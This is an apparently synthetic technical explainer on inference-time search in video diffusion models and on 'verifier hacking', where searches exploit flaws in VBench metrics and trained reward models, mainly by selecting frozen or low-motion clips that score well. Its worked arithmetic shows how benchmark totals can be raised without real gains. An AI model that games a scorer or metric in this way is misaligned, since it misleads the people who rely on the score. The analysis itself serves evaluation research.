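# Inference-time search and verifier hacking in video diffusion models

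## How a video diffusion model generates, and what there is to search

Inference-time search, also called test-time scaling, is a way to get better output from a trained generative model by using more computation during generation, without further training. In its simplest form for video, a program generates many candidate clips for the same text prompt, an automatic scorer, usually called a verifier, rates each one, and the program keeps the clip with the highest score. Researchers developed the idea for large language models and then applied it to images and video. The verifier is the weak point because it measures quality only approximately, and a search through enough candidates can turn up clips that score well for the wrong reasons.

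### From noise to video

A text-to-video diffusion model turns random noise into a short clip that fits a written prompt. Wan, an open family of models from Alibaba, is a typical example, and many search experiments use it. The paper *Wan* (Wan Team, 2025) describes a system with three parts: an autoencoder, a text encoder and a diffusion transformer. The autoencoder compresses a video by a factor of 4 in time and 8 in both height and width, producing a grid of numbers with 16 channels called the latent. A clip of 81 frames at 480 by 832 pixels holds about 97 million colour values, while its latent holds about 2.1 million numbers. The text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, and the transformer removes noise from latents.

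Training teaches the transformer to undo a known corruption. The procedure takes the latent x₀ of a real video, draws Gaussian noise ε of the same shape, picks a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

x_t = (1 − t)·x₀ + t·ε

At t = 0 the mixture is the clean latent, and at t = 1 it is pure noise (some papers reverse the numbering). The network takes x_t, t and the prompt, and predicts the velocity v = ε − x₀, which points from the video towards the noise. Training a network this way is called flow matching, and the resulting models are called flow models. Older diffusion models predict the noise, but Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal-rCM* that the noise, the velocity and the clean data are interchangeable as targets, because simple algebra converts an ideal prediction of one into an ideal prediction of another. The term "diffusion model" commonly covers both families.

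Generation runs the path backwards. The program draws a latent of pure noise and then repeats one operation, the denoising step, typically around 50 times:

x_next = x_t + (t_next − t)·v

Because t_next is smaller than t, each step moves the latent slightly against the velocity, away from noise. After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder turns the latent into pixels. At any point, x_t − t·v gives a clean estimate, a one-shot prediction of the finished latent. Early estimates are poor because the same noisy latent is compatible with many different videos, and the prediction averages over them. *Inference-Time Text-to-Video Alignment with Diffusion Latent Beam Search* (Oshima, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) identifies errors from scoring these estimates as a main obstacle to searching during generation.

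Wan, CogVideoX and HunyuanVideo each denoise all frames of a clip together. The transformer's attention connects every patch of every frame with every other patch, so the end of a clip can influence its beginning. *Hierarchical Denoising For Multi-Step Visual Reasoning* (2026) explains that this is an advantage because all frames remain noisy during the intermediate steps, which lets information spread across the sequence before anything is final.

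Autoregressive video models work in order instead. They split the clip into frames or chunks x¹, x², …, xᴺ and generate each one from those before it:

p(x) = p(x¹)·p(x² | x¹)· … ·p(xᴺ | x¹, …, xᴺ⁻¹)

An autoregressive model still denoises step by step within each chunk. Generating in chunks suits streaming because a viewer can watch the first chunk while the model works on the next, and *Q-ARVD* (2026) describes the field as shifting in this direction. However, mistakes accumulate because a model trained on clean past frames has to continue from its own imperfect ones, and quality tends to decay over time unless training accounts for this. *Video-Mirai* (2026) names CausVid, MAGI-1 and SkyReels-V2 as examples of autoregressive models. Early in generation, a search can score a few finished frames from an autoregressive model, whose later frames don't exist yet, or a rough version of the entire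 clip from a joint model.

### What a search can vary

Running more denoising steps improves samples, but the gains flatten after a few dozen. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) proposed using extra computation to search for better noise, building on earlier findings that some noises lead to better samples than others.

The sampler determines how much noise a search can choose. The update rule above numerically solves an ordinary differential equation (ODE) and contains no randomness. *CachedSearch* (Saini, Birkbeck and colleagues, 2026) states that in Wan, the seed, which fixes the starting noise, therefore fully determines the video. A search can draw new starting noise, but copying a half-denoised latent gains nothing because both copies end as the same clip.

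A stochastic differential equation (SDE) adds fresh noise at every step, so copies of one latent drift apart and a search can branch anywhere. Older diffusion samplers often have this randomness built in, with a setting η that runs from 0 (deterministic) to 1 (fully stochastic). Flow models do not, but a conversion exists, and Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Flow Models via Stochastic Generation and Rollover Budget Forcing*, give a full account of it. They replace the ODE dx = v·dt with

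dx = [v − (g²/2)·s]·dt + g·dw

Here dw is random noise, g is a strength that the user can choose at each time, and s is the score, the direction in which a noisy latent becomes more probable. Computing the score needs no extra network, because for the straight-line path above their formula reduces to s = −(x_t + (1 − t)·v)/t, where the expression in brackets is the model's estimate of the noise in x_t. Since generation runs from t = 1 down to t = 0, the correction term removes somewhat more noise than the ODE would, and the random term adds new noise in its place. In theory the two effects balance exactly, so the latents have the same distribution at every noise level as they do under the ODE. Setting g = 0 recovers the ODE. Kim and colleagues tested the conversion on images, and *Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search* (He, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used it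 for Wan and HunyuanVideo.

A search can still branch when the sampler is deterministic. One algorithm that Ma and colleagues tried stops the ODE partway, adds several different noises to the unfinished sample, and denoises each version again from the slightly noisier level. A search can also vary the wording of the prompt, and *Rethinking Prompt Design for Inference-time Scaling in Text-to-Visual Generation* (2025) reports that prompts refined on one model often work well on others.

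### Generator, verifier and search algorithm

*Video-T1* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) describes video search in terms of three functions. The generator takes a prompt and starting noise and returns a video. The verifier takes a video and the prompt and returns one number. The search algorithm takes the generator, the verifier, N starting noises and the prompt, and returns a single video. The simplest algorithm is best-of-N, which generates N complete videos from independent noises and keeps the one with the highest verifier score. More elaborate algorithms keep a set of partly denoised candidates, called particles, and copy or drop them based on their scores. The parts are largely interchangeable, so a result about one combination may not hold for another.

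More candidates help only if the verifier can pick out the good ones. In *Sampling headroom is not selection gain*, Jiang, Lu and Gao (2026) measured the quality of the best candidate separately from the verifier's ability to pick it. They used 192 scenes from Physics-IQ, a benchmark that tests whether a generated continuation of a scene obeys physics. Increasing the number of candidates from 4 to 16 raised the quality of the best one by 9.23 points. Three verifiers, including VideoReward, a reward model trained on human preferences, did not reliably recover that gain.

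A small model in the same paper makes the dependence exact. Suppose that true quality Q and verifier score S are both standard normal variables with correlation ρ, so that

Q = ρ·S + √(1 − ρ²)·E

where E is independent noise. Picking the candidate with the highest S says nothing about E, which averages zero. The expected quality of the pick is therefore ρ times the expected maximum of S, and since S and Q have the same distribution, that is ρ times the expected quality of the truly best candidate. A verifier with ρ = 0.5 captures half of what is available, whatever the number of candidates. Jiang and colleagues found that correlation did explain a large share of the recovered gain in their data (R² = 0.629). The model is optimistic in one respect, however. It assumes that the relation between score and quality is the same everywhere, so a wider search with a positive ρ can never do harm.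 Real verifiers may track quality well among ordinary videos and badly among the rare ones with extreme scores, and those are the ones that a wide search selects.

### How papers count the cost

Papers usually measure compute by the number of function evaluations (NFE), a count of calls to the generator's network. Ma and colleagues count both the calls that produce the final sample and those used for search. Oshima and colleagues count 3,200 NFE for 64 videos, or 50 per video. Saini and colleagues also use 50 steps but count 100 calls per video, because their sampler uses classifier-free guidance, which runs the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference. NFE figures from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

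NFE also excludes the verifier's computation. Saini and colleagues leave it out of their compute estimate, which hardly matters because they score only eight frames of each finished video. Oshima and colleagues score candidates throughout denoising and have to decode a latent each time, and decoding and scoring take up most of their method's computation. *LatSearch* (2026) also treats full decoding as computationally demanding and proposes scoring latents directly. Some verifiers call the generator again, so Jiang and colleagues account separately for generation, checks that reuse the generator, and calls to an outside reward model.

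### What the search is aiming at

Kim and colleagues and He and colleagues define the goal with the same formula. Let p_pre(x) be the probability with which the generator produces the video x, and r(x) its verifier score. The target distribution is

p(x) = p_pre(x)·exp(r(x)/α) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. This is the distribution with the highest value of average score minus α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p_pre, a standard measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. The number α thus sets the price of departing from the generator's normal behaviour. Take two videos that the generator makes equally often, with scores one point apart. At α = 1 the target favours the higher-scoring one by a factor of about 2.7, and at α = 0.1 by a factor of about 22,000. A very large α gives back the original generator.

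No one can sample from this distribution directly, because computing Z would mean summing over every possible video, so search methods approximate it. He et al. describe best-of-N as a crude approximation, which draws from p_pre and weights by score only at the end, while particle methods apply the weighting during sampling. In best-of-N, the number of candidates N plays the role of α, and a larger N favours high scores more strongly.

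The factor p_pre offers some protection against a flawed score, because a garbled clip that the generator would almost never produce stays improbable even if the verifier rates it highly. It offers little protection against defects that the generator produces often. Oshima and colleagues list motionless scenes among the common faults of generated video, and a search can easily find more of them.

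Fine-tuning on a reward has a similar goal but changes the generator's weights. Search leaves the weights unchanged and only selects among outputs the generator could already have produced. Ma and colleagues argue that their selected samples therefore stayed within the learned distribution, whereas earlier work had found that long fine-tuning on a single image score can collapse a model onto one type of high-scoring picture. The two approaches can be combined. Fine-tuning raised a preference score for Stable Diffusion XL, an image model, from 22.39 to 22.54, and Ma and colleagues raised it to 23.54 by adding search. That score was part of the verifier that guided the search, though, so the second increase is weak evidence of better pictures.

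### Verifier hacking

Verifier hacking means exploiting flaws in the score that guides a search, so that the score rises without any improvement in the quality it stands for. The term comes from Ma and colleagues, who studied only images and modelled it on "reward hacking" in reinforcement learning. They first saw the effect when they used image classifiers to choose among samples from a model trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The chosen images were easier to classify but more alike, and they grew more alike as the search used more computation. A second experiment used FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model. Selecting for an aesthetic score raised that score from 5.79 to 6.38 but lowered CLIPScore, a measure of fit to the prompt, from 0.71 to 0.69. Selecting for CLIPScore raised it to 0.82 but lowered the aesthetic score to 5.68. This is a mild case, since a language model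 gave both sets higher overall grades than the unsearched images. Ma and colleagues attribute the hacking partly to best-of-N, which draws from all possible noise and so quickly finds samples that the verifier is biased towards.

### Why video is harder than images

Generating a candidate video takes far more computation than generating an image. The computation for attention grows with the square of the number of patches, and an 81-frame Wan clip has 21 times as many patches as a single image of the same size, so it needs about 440 times as much attention computation. Saini and colleagues measured 68.3 seconds for one such clip with the smallest Wan model on a modern GPU, and about 547 seconds for a best-of-8 search. An entire search by He and colleagues with Stable Diffusion 2.1, a small image model, took 30 seconds. Video searches therefore tend to examine few candidates, or to score candidates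 before they are finished, which makes the scores less reliable.

A video also has more qualities to judge, and they do not always improve together. The frames have to look right, the subject has to keep its shape from one frame to the next, the movement has to be plausible, and all of it has to match the prompt. When He and colleagues used best-of-N to select HunyuanVideo clips by their VideoReward scores, a benchmark score for the rendering of people rose from 90.28 to 91.31, while the physics score fell from 56.10 to 47.62. The right balance also depends on the prompt. Oshima and colleagues compared automatic metrics with ratings from Gemini, Google's vision-language model, and found that the amount of motion mattered more than consistency for prompts that describe vigorous action, and less for calm ones. They also warn that a search that rewards only consistency or frame quality can reduce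 motion. A subject that doesn't move keeps its shape, so a nearly still video can score well on consistency.

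## How VBench metrics are computed, and why a still video scores well

The consistency score is one of 16 metrics in VBench, a benchmark for comparing text-to-video models. *VBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2023) splits video quality into separate dimensions because a single number hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. Each dimension has about 100 prompts and its own automatic measure. Seven measures assess how the video looks, ignoring the prompt, and nine assess how well it matches the prompt. None of them needs a human rater, so they can also serve as verifiers. Oshima and colleagues built their guiding score from six such metrics.

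A frozen clip, made by repeating one generated frame, is a simple test of these formulas. Someone who asks for a galloping horse wants to see it move, yet most of the quality metrics give the frozen clip a perfect or near-perfect score.

### Consistency between frames

For subject consistency, an image network called DINO turns each frame into a feature vector d_t of length 1, a list of numbers that describes the frame's content. The dot product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the vectors are identical. A clip of T frames scores

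S_subject = 1/(T − 1) · Σ ½·(d₁·d_t + d_{t−1}·d_t), summed over t = 2, …, T

The first product compares each frame with the opening frame and detects slow drift. The second compares it with the preceding frame and detects sudden jumps. In a frozen clip all the vectors are the same, so every product is 1 and the score is 1, the maximum.

Huang and colleagues chose DINO because it is not trained to ignore differences between members of the same class, so its features change when one cow turns into another. The features can also change when the same cow turns its head. Suppose a running dog has an average similarity of 0.98 to the preceding frame but only 0.86 to the first frame, because its pose and the camera angle have changed. The clip scores 0.92, the average of the two, even though the dog is rendered correctly throughout.

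Background consistency uses the same formula with vectors from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. A still video again scores exactly 1. A video that pans across a landscape can lose points as new scenery enters the frame, even if the scenery is flawless.

Temporal flickering is an unwanted, rapid change in fine detail. VBench measures it through the mean absolute error (MAE) between consecutive frames, which is the average difference between pixel values at the same position:

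S_flicker = (255 − MAE)/255

The largest possible difference is 255. A frozen clip has an MAE of 0 and scores 1. The formula cannot separate flicker from movement, because a car crossing the picture also changes pixel values. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by using prompts for motionless scenes and discarding any clip in which they detect movement. They also asked people to compare the models' flicker on static, slightly moving and moving clips. The results on the three sets correlated at about 0.99, so the restriction has little effect on model rankings. But a search that applies the formula to an ordinary prompt has no such filter, so it penalises all movement.

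Motion smoothness measures how predictable movement is over short intervals. The program deletes every second frame and uses a frame-interpolation network to reconstruct the missing frames from their neighbours. It then computes the MAE between the reconstructed and original frames and converts it to a score with the same formula as for flickering. Interpolation works best when objects follow simple paths over a few frames, so jerky motion produces large errors. Fast motion is also harder to reconstruct than slow motion. In a frozen clip, each deleted frame is identical to its neighbours, so the error is close to 0 and the score is close to 1.

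### Frame quality and fit to the prompt

Two metrics rate frames one at a time. For aesthetic quality, a predictor from the organisation LAION scores each frame from 0 to 10 on composition, colour and artistic merit. For imaging quality, a network called MUSIQ, trained on rated smartphone photographs, scores each frame from 0 to 100 based on blur, noise and exposure. VBench rescales both scores to between 0 and 1 and averages each over the clip.

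Neither average measures change over time, so freezing a typical frame leaves both scores unchanged. Freezing a good frame raises them, since a clip's average rating can't exceed that of its best frame. Oshima and colleagues point out that rapid motion also lowers the ratings of individual frames by causing blur and abrupt changes of composition.

Oshima and colleagues compute text-video consistency with ViCLIP, a network trained on captioned videos. They sample eight frames, encode them as one vector and the prompt as another, and take the cosine similarity between the two. A frozen clip's score depends on the prompt. A single picture can match "a lighthouse at dusk" completely. It should match "a man sits down and then stands up" less well, although a picture of a man on a chair still shares much of the sentence's content.

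Several of VBench's other prompt metrics also work frame by frame. The object class score is the share of frames in which a detector finds the requested object. A frozen clip with the object in view scores 100%, while a moving clip loses points whenever the object leaves the picture. Human action is harder to satisfy with a still image because a classifier has to recognise the requested action from 16 frames examined together, though some actions are recognisable from a single pose.

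### Dynamic degree

Huang and colleagues write that they added dynamic degree because a completely static video can score well on the other temporal metrics. They observed that some models produced still clips even for prompts describing movement, which gave those models an unfair advantage. To measure dynamic degree, VBench uses a program called RAFT to estimate optical flow, which is how far each part of the picture moves between consecutive frames. It averages the largest 5% of these movements, so that a small moving object still counts, and uses the result to classify the clip as static or not. A model's dynamic degree is the percentage of its clips that are not static.

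The metric is therefore a yes/no judgement on each video. This is adequate for comparing models over many prompts but gives a search little guidance, because two candidates that pass the threshold receive the same score even if one shows a sprint and the other a slow drift. A search can favour less and less motion without penalty until the clip falls below the threshold. Optical flow also measures only the amount of movement, so a shaking camera or a melting face can pass just as a galloping horse can.

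Oshima and colleagues replaced the threshold with a continuous score. They add up the size of the flow v_t over all pairs of consecutive frames and take a logarithm:

R_dynamic = log(Σ‖v_t‖)/16

Dividing by 16 brings the values into roughly the same range as the other metrics. With a natural logarithm, halving all the movement in a clip lowers the score by ln 2/16, or about 0.043, whatever the starting level. In a sum with equal weights, a rise in subject consistency from 0.940 to 0.983 cancels that loss. The continuous version falls with every reduction in motion, but only slightly until the clip is almost still, when the logarithm falls steeply. Oshima and colleagues give dynamic degree more weight for prompts that call for vigorous motion.

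The four models that Huang and colleagues first tested show the conflict between consistency and motion. LaVie scored 91.41% on subject consistency and 97.47% on background consistency, but its dynamic degree was only 49.72%. VideoCrafter scored lower on the two consistency metrics, at 86.24% and 92.88%, but its dynamic degree was 89.72%. Huang and colleagues suggest that LaVie probably benefited from relatively static scenes, and they use the word "cheat" for this effect. The comparison is weak evidence on its own, because the two models differ in many other ways and VideoCrafter may have been worse at keeping objects intact.

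VBench's human study does not establish whether the metrics are safe to use for search. Annotators compared pairs of videos on one dimension at a time, and their preferences correlated highly with the metrics. But an annotator who judges subject consistency alone can correctly prefer a frozen clip. The study also computed its correlations across models, with one data point per model. A metric that ranks four models correctly may still be poor at ranking clips from a single model, which is what a search requires.

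### What motion is worth in the total score

VBench's leaderboard combines the 16 metrics into one total, and dynamic degree has the smallest weight among the quality metrics. AISBench's *VBench 1.0*, the documentation of a testing tool that follows the official code, describes the first step, which rescales each raw score x to

n = (x − min)/(max − min)

The minimum and maximum are constants. For most metrics the maximum is the best score that Huang and colleagues found among real clips retrieved for the prompts, and the minimum comes from deliberately bad input, such as noise or unrelated frames joined together. The leaderboard's settings, in a file on Hugging Face, give dynamic degree a weight of 0.5 and every other metric a weight of 1. They also weight quality four times as heavily as the semantic score S, the average of the nine prompt metrics:

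Q = (n_subject + n_background + n_flicker + n_smooth + n_aesthetic + n_imaging + 0.5·n_dynamic)/6.5

Total = (4·Q + S)/5

These formulas reproduce the published results. The VBench leaderboard lists a quality score of 85.70 and a total score of 85.06 for Google's Veo 3, and applying the formulas to the model's individual metric scores gives the same numbers.

If a model's clips all go from moving to still, its total score falls by 100 × 0.8 × 0.5/6.5 = 6.15 points. Smaller losses are easy to offset because of the rescaling. Motion smoothness is rescaled from a narrow range, 0.706 to 0.9975, so one percentage point of smoothness adds about seven times as much to the total as one percentage point of dynamic degree. A 10-point drop in dynamic degree lowers the total by 0.62 points, which can be offset by a gain of 1.5 points in smoothness, 4.3 points in subject consistency, or 5 points in aesthetic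 quality.

The table shows what would happen if every clip from a model froze, assuming that flickering, smoothness and the two consistency metrics all reach their maximum, and that frame quality and the semantic score stay the same. Holding the semantic score constant is generous, because frozen clips would probably lose points on human action.

| Metric | Value of one percentage point in the total | Change if Veo 3 froze | Change if VideoCrafter froze |
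|---|---|---|---|
| Subject consistency | 0.14 | +0.38 | +1.98 |
| Background consistency | 0.17 | +0.52 | +1.19 |
| Temporal flickering | 0.33 | +0.23 | +0.80 |
| Motion smoothness | 0.42 | +0.25 | +3.36 |
| Dynamic degree | 0.06 | −4.46 | −5.52 |
| Aesthetic quality | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Imaging quality | 0.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Net change | | −3.08 | +1.81 |

Freezing its videos would lower Veo 3's total score, because its consistency and smoothness scores have little room to rise. To make up the remaining 3.08 points, its aesthetic and imaging scores would each have to rise by 12.5 percentage points, to about 76 and 81. For comparison, EasyAnimate scores 69.48 on aesthetic quality and Wan 2.2 scores 71.75 on imaging quality, both of which are unusually high. VideoCrafter's total would rise, because its moving clips were so inconsistent that the gains from freezing them would more than offset the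 penalty for lack of motion. The official total therefore discourages completely still videos only when the generator is good.

The same arithmetic applies to a search that scores single clips with these weights. For a single clip, dynamic degree is either 0 or 1 and contributes at most 0.5 to the weighted sum, so a frozen candidate beats a moving one if its combined lead on the other rescaled metrics exceeds 0.5. Excluding flickering, its lead over a moving clip with VideoCrafter's average scores is 0.53, so the frozen clip narrowly wins. Its lead over a clip with Veo 3's averages is only 0.09, so the moving clip wins. If the score guiding the search omits dynamic degree, the frozen clip wins in both cases.

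Among the entries that the VBench team evaluated, the seven with the highest totals all have a dynamic degree above 91%, so low-motion models do not dominate the leaderboard. Luma has a dynamic degree of 44.26% and ranks 18th with a total of 83.61. If it matched the leader's dynamic degree of 95.56%, it would gain 3.16 points and move up to third. Developers of a competitive model therefore have an incentive to make its videos pass the motion threshold as often as possible.

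Two leaderboard entries for the smallest Wan 2.1 model show that a moderate loss of motion can leave the quality score almost unchanged. The Wan team generated the clips for the first entry, and the VBench team generated those for the second. Dynamic degree was 85.56% in the first and 65.19% in the second, which lowered the second entry's quality score by about 1.6 points. But the second set of clips was smoother, more consistent and more attractive frame by frame, which raised its score by about 1.5 points. The final quality scores were 85.30 and 85.23. The leaderboard gives no reason for the differences between the clips, and the teams may have used different prompts or settings.

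### Motion and measured quality across models

*Evaluation of Text-to-Video Generation Models* (2024) studies this conflict most directly. It proposes DEVIL, a protocol that mainly evaluates motion, using about 800 prompts spread evenly over five grades, from nearly static scenes to extremely rapid change. Earlier benchmarks, including VBench, had far more prompts for calm scenes than for rapid change.

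DEVIL gives each video a dynamics score that combines seven measures of change. Some compare neighbouring frames, for instance by optical flow, while others measure repetition between longer segments or variation over the entire clip. The weights come from a linear regression on six people's ratings of videos from six models. On held-out videos, the combined scores for the three time scales had correlations of 0.958 to 0.980 with the human ratings. Optical flow alone reached 0.931, so this simpler measure also matches human perception of motion closely.

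The study then correlated the dynamics score with common quality metrics, separately for each of the six models. All the correlations were negative:

| Quality metric | Correlation with dynamics, range over six models |
|---|---|
| Subject consistency | −0.87 to −0.91 |
| Background consistency | −0.73 to −0.86 |
| Motion smoothness | −0.54 to −0.75 |
| Naturalness, as rated by Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.36 to −0.50 |
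| Aesthetic score | −0.15 to −0.40 |

These figures are more relevant to search than VBench's comparison of four models because they describe differences between videos from the same generator. With a correlation near −0.9, choosing clips by subject consistency is almost the same as choosing the clips that change least. But the prompts also varied, and calm prompts produce calm videos, so the correlation may be weaker among candidates for a single prompt, which are what a search compares.

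Part of the correlation with subject consistency also follows from the definitions. One of DEVIL's seven measures is the variance of the DINO features over the frames of a clip. For vectors of length 1,

variance = 1 − (average of d_s·d_t over all pairs of frames)

Subject consistency is an average over some of the same dot products, so the two quantities must largely move in opposite directions, whatever the video looks like. This makes the coefficient less impressive as a discovery, but it confirms the problem with the metric, which measures a lack of change in general and cannot single out unwanted change.

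Videos with more motion may be worse, so a negative correlation with motion does not prove that a metric is wrong. Gemini rated naturalness by looking for faults such as a cat with an extra leg, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with human ones. They also fell as motion increased, though less steeply than the consistency scores, so current generators seem to make more mistakes in videos with more motion. A verifier that prefers calm clips is then partly right about visible faults, but it still fails a user who asked for action.

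*Evaluation of Text-to-Video Generation Models* reports that Runway's GEN-2, a leading model, scores high on quality because it typically generates slow-motion videos. Pika and VideoCrafter2 also produced mostly low-motion clips. To remove this advantage, DEVIL divides the range of dynamics scores into 12 equal intervals, averages quality within each interval, and then averages the 12 results. An interval with no videos counts as zero. GEN-2 scored 93.4 in the low third of the range, 45.4 in the middle and 0 at the top, for an overall score of 43.6. FreeNoise-Lavie, whose motion was more varied, scored only 65.9 in the low third but 66.3 overall. A model that produced only frozen clips would fill one interval, so it could score at most one twelfth of the maximum, or about 8.

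GEN-2 and LaVie are the clearest reported cases of models that benefited from low motion under standard metrics. Neither paper shows that a developer reduced motion to raise a score, and *Evaluation of Text-to-Video Generation Models* offers another explanation. Most clips in WebVid-2M, a popular training set, have little motion, so a model can learn from its data to generate videos with little motion. Although the motion in GEN-2's videos stayed within a narrow range, GEN-2 was the best of the ten models at giving more motion to prompts that described more of it, scoring 82.5 out of 100.

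DEVIL's correction works on a collection of videos, so it cannot rank two candidates for one prompt. A search would need a different rule, such as comparing each clip's motion with the amount the prompt calls for.

### VBench-2.0 and WorldJen

By 2025, leading models scored so highly on VBench that several of its metrics no longer distinguished between them. *VBench-2.0* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced 18 new dimensions covering human bodies, creativity, control, physics and common sense. It no longer includes dynamic degree. Many of the new prompts require something to change, and the benchmark checks whether it did. It mostly does this by asking a vision-language model questions about the video, or by having that model describe the video and a language model compare the description with the prompt.

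One prompt describes a river changing colour. The evaluation checks whether the river is mostly blue at the start, whether it is mostly brown at the end, and whether the colour changes. A frozen clip of a blue river passes only the first check. It scores one third if the dimension averages the answers, and zero if all three must be correct. Other prompts specify a series of actions, a camera movement, or a dog that runs from one side of a sofa to the front. Ten of the 18 dimensions test change over time in this way, so generating still videos is a poor strategy for the benchmark as a whole.

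A frozen video still has an advantage on some of the other dimensions. VBench-2.0 measures whether a person keeps the same identity by comparing facial features between frames, and a frozen face matches itself perfectly. A frozen clip also passes the questions about whether clothing stays the same. VBench-2.0 checks anatomy frame by frame, so repeating one well-formed frame is enough. A search guided by these dimensions alone would favor still videos, as would one guided by subject consistency. For scene geometry, Zheng and colleagues tried to correct for motion. They match visual landmarks between frames and adjust the frame spacing to the camera's estimated speed, so that slow videos do not have an easier task. This should help with slow clips but not with frozen ones, because identical frames match at any spacing.

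Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits (2026), in *WORLDJEN*, criticise both versions of VBench. They argue that the older metrics shrink frames to 224 by 224 pixels, which hides small faults, and that vision-language models tend to answer "yes" to questions such as whether the physics is correct unless the failure is extreme. Their benchmark, WorldJen, replaces yes/no answers with grades from 1 to 5. For each prompt, a language model writes ten questions on every applicable dimension, covering expected events and likely failures. Gemini 3 Flash then grades the video at full resolution. The prompts test many dimensions at once, so the same clip has to meet requirements for both stability and motion.

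WorldJen also includes dynamic degree, as one of 16 equally weighted dimensions in the score that decides which model wins on a prompt. If all 16 apply, a still clip that receives 1 instead of 5 for dynamic degree loses 4/16, or 0.25, from its average. An improvement of 0.8 on each of the benchmark's five dimensions for motion and stability, which include subject consistency and flickering, would cancel the loss. For a prompt about vigorous action, the clip should also lose marks under semantic adherence and physical mechanics because events are missing. For a calm prompt it might lose very little, and a low-motion clip that shows the main event could still do well.

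Inbasekar and colleagues compared WorldJen's results with 2,696 human judgements on videos from six models. WorldJen's ranking of the models matched the human ranking exactly, which had a 1 in 720 chance of happening at random. As with VBench, this is evidence that the grades can rank models, but it does not show that they can pick the best of many clips from one model.

A search could also exploit WorldJen's choice of frames. For motion smoothness, flickering, physical mechanics and two other dimensions, the evaluator examines only about 12 of the first 60 frames, which cover roughly two seconds at 30 frames per second. Inbasekar and colleagues reason that motion faults are most apparent when an action begins. A clip that stays nearly still for two seconds and then moves badly would escape those checks. But dynamic degree uses 32 frames from the entire clip, so the late movement would still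 count toward that score.

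## Trained reward models and vision-language judges

VBench measures quality against a definition set in advance. To build a trained reward model, developers instead collect human judgements of many generated videos and train a network to predict them, so nobody has to write a formula for a good video. VideoReward, which several of the search experiments above used, is a useful example because its developers tested each design choice separately.

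### How VideoReward learns from human choices

For *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated 108,000 videos from 16,000 prompts using 12 text-to-video models. They formed 182,000 pairs of videos that shared a prompt but came from different models. For each pair, annotators chose the better video or declared a tie separately on visual quality, motion quality and text alignment. Visual quality covers what a single frame can show, such as sharpness, detail and correct anatomy. Motion quality covers stability between frames, natural movement and whether the video has enough motion. Text alignment is how well the video matches the prompt.

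The network starts from Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, meaning a language model that also accepts images. It receives two frames per second of video and outputs one score for each question. The standard way to learn scores from choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each video a score r and assumes that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability it assigns to the annotators' choices. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so the scores have no natural zero, and a score of −1.9 means little by itself.

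The basic model has no place for ties, and Liu and colleagues found that it often assigned clearly different scores to videos that people considered equal. They therefore used an extended version:

P(people prefer A to B) = exp(r_A)/(exp(r_A) + θ·exp(r_B)), with θ = 5

The same formula with A and B exchanged gives the probability that people prefer B, and the remainder is the probability of a tie. If the scores are equal, the probability of a tie is two thirds. If A leads by one point, the model predicts that people prefer A 35% of the time, prefer B 7% of the time and see no difference 58% of the time. When a search picks the top scorer from many similar candidates, the winner often leads by one point or less.

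The main alternative to training on choices between two videos is regression, which trains the network to reproduce a grade. Liu and colleagues could compare the two methods directly because the same annotators had also graded each video from 1 to 5. Switching from grades to choices raised agreement with people from 70.2% to 72.6% overall, and from 65.6% to 73.5% on motion. People can often see which of two clips has better motion even when they would give both the same grade.

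The order of the input also matters, because each position in the network can use only what comes before it. Liu and colleagues compute the visual and motion scores after the video but before the prompt, and the text score after both. This prevents the same video from receiving different visual scores with different prompts, as it could in the usual arrangement, but the motion score then cannot depend on how much motion the prompt calls for. The network is instructed to give largely static videos a low motion score, which penalises both a frozen horse race and a correctly motionless landscape.

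Most uses add or average the three scores, so a gain on one can hide a loss on another. Liu and colleagues showed this by steering a generator with only the visual and motion scores. Steered videos beat unsteered ones on motion in 93% of comparisons and on visual quality in 86%, but on text alignment in only 27%.

### VideoScore, VisionReward and VideoScore2

*VideoScore* (2024) trains a regression model to predict human grades of generated videos. Twenty raters graded 37,600 videos from 11 generators on five aspects, including dynamic degree.

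Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *VisionReward*, break quality down into 64 yes/no questions, such as whether the camera is stable and whether the details are refined. Annotators answered them for 33,000 videos, of which 30,000 came from three generators and 3,000 were real. A vision-language model learns to answer the questions, and the score is a weighted count of the favourable answers:

R = Σ wᵢ·aᵢ, where aᵢ is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no"

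The weights come from a logistic regression on 1,795 pairs of videos that people had compared. Xu and colleagues set negative weights to zero, since a "yes" is always meant to be favourable.

The score is a sum, and motion contributes very little to it. Videos from CogVideoX-5B scored 4.303 on average, of which the questions about motion supplied 0.053, or about 1%. Xu and colleagues then fine-tuned this generator on pairs ranked by the score. The total rose to 4.515, but the motion part fell to 0.034, while the part for objects keeping their shape rose from 0.653 to 0.741. The gain in shape was more than four times the loss in motion, so the exchange raised the total. A search guided by the same total would also select for such exchanges. Fine-tuning only on pairs in which the winner was at least as good on every dimension reduced the loss of motion but did not remove it.

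For *VideoScore2*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a model that writes out its reasoning before it grades visual quality, text alignment and physical consistency from 1 to 5. Fifteen annotators graded 27,168 videos from 22 generators and wrote short comments, which Claude Sonnet 4, a general model from Anthropic, expanded into full explanations. Claude also graded the videos, and where its grade differed from the human one by two points, the training label was the average of the two, so the labels are not purely human.

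VideoScore2 dropped the dynamic degree score, which measures the amount of motion, because the right amount depends mostly on the prompt. That is reasonable, but it leaves text alignment as the main check on clips with too little motion. To convert grades into decimals, the published formula multiplies the most likely grade by the model's probability for it, so a 4 with 70% probability becomes 2.8 and ranks below a 3 with 100% probability. A search using this score would favour clips that the model grades with high confidence.

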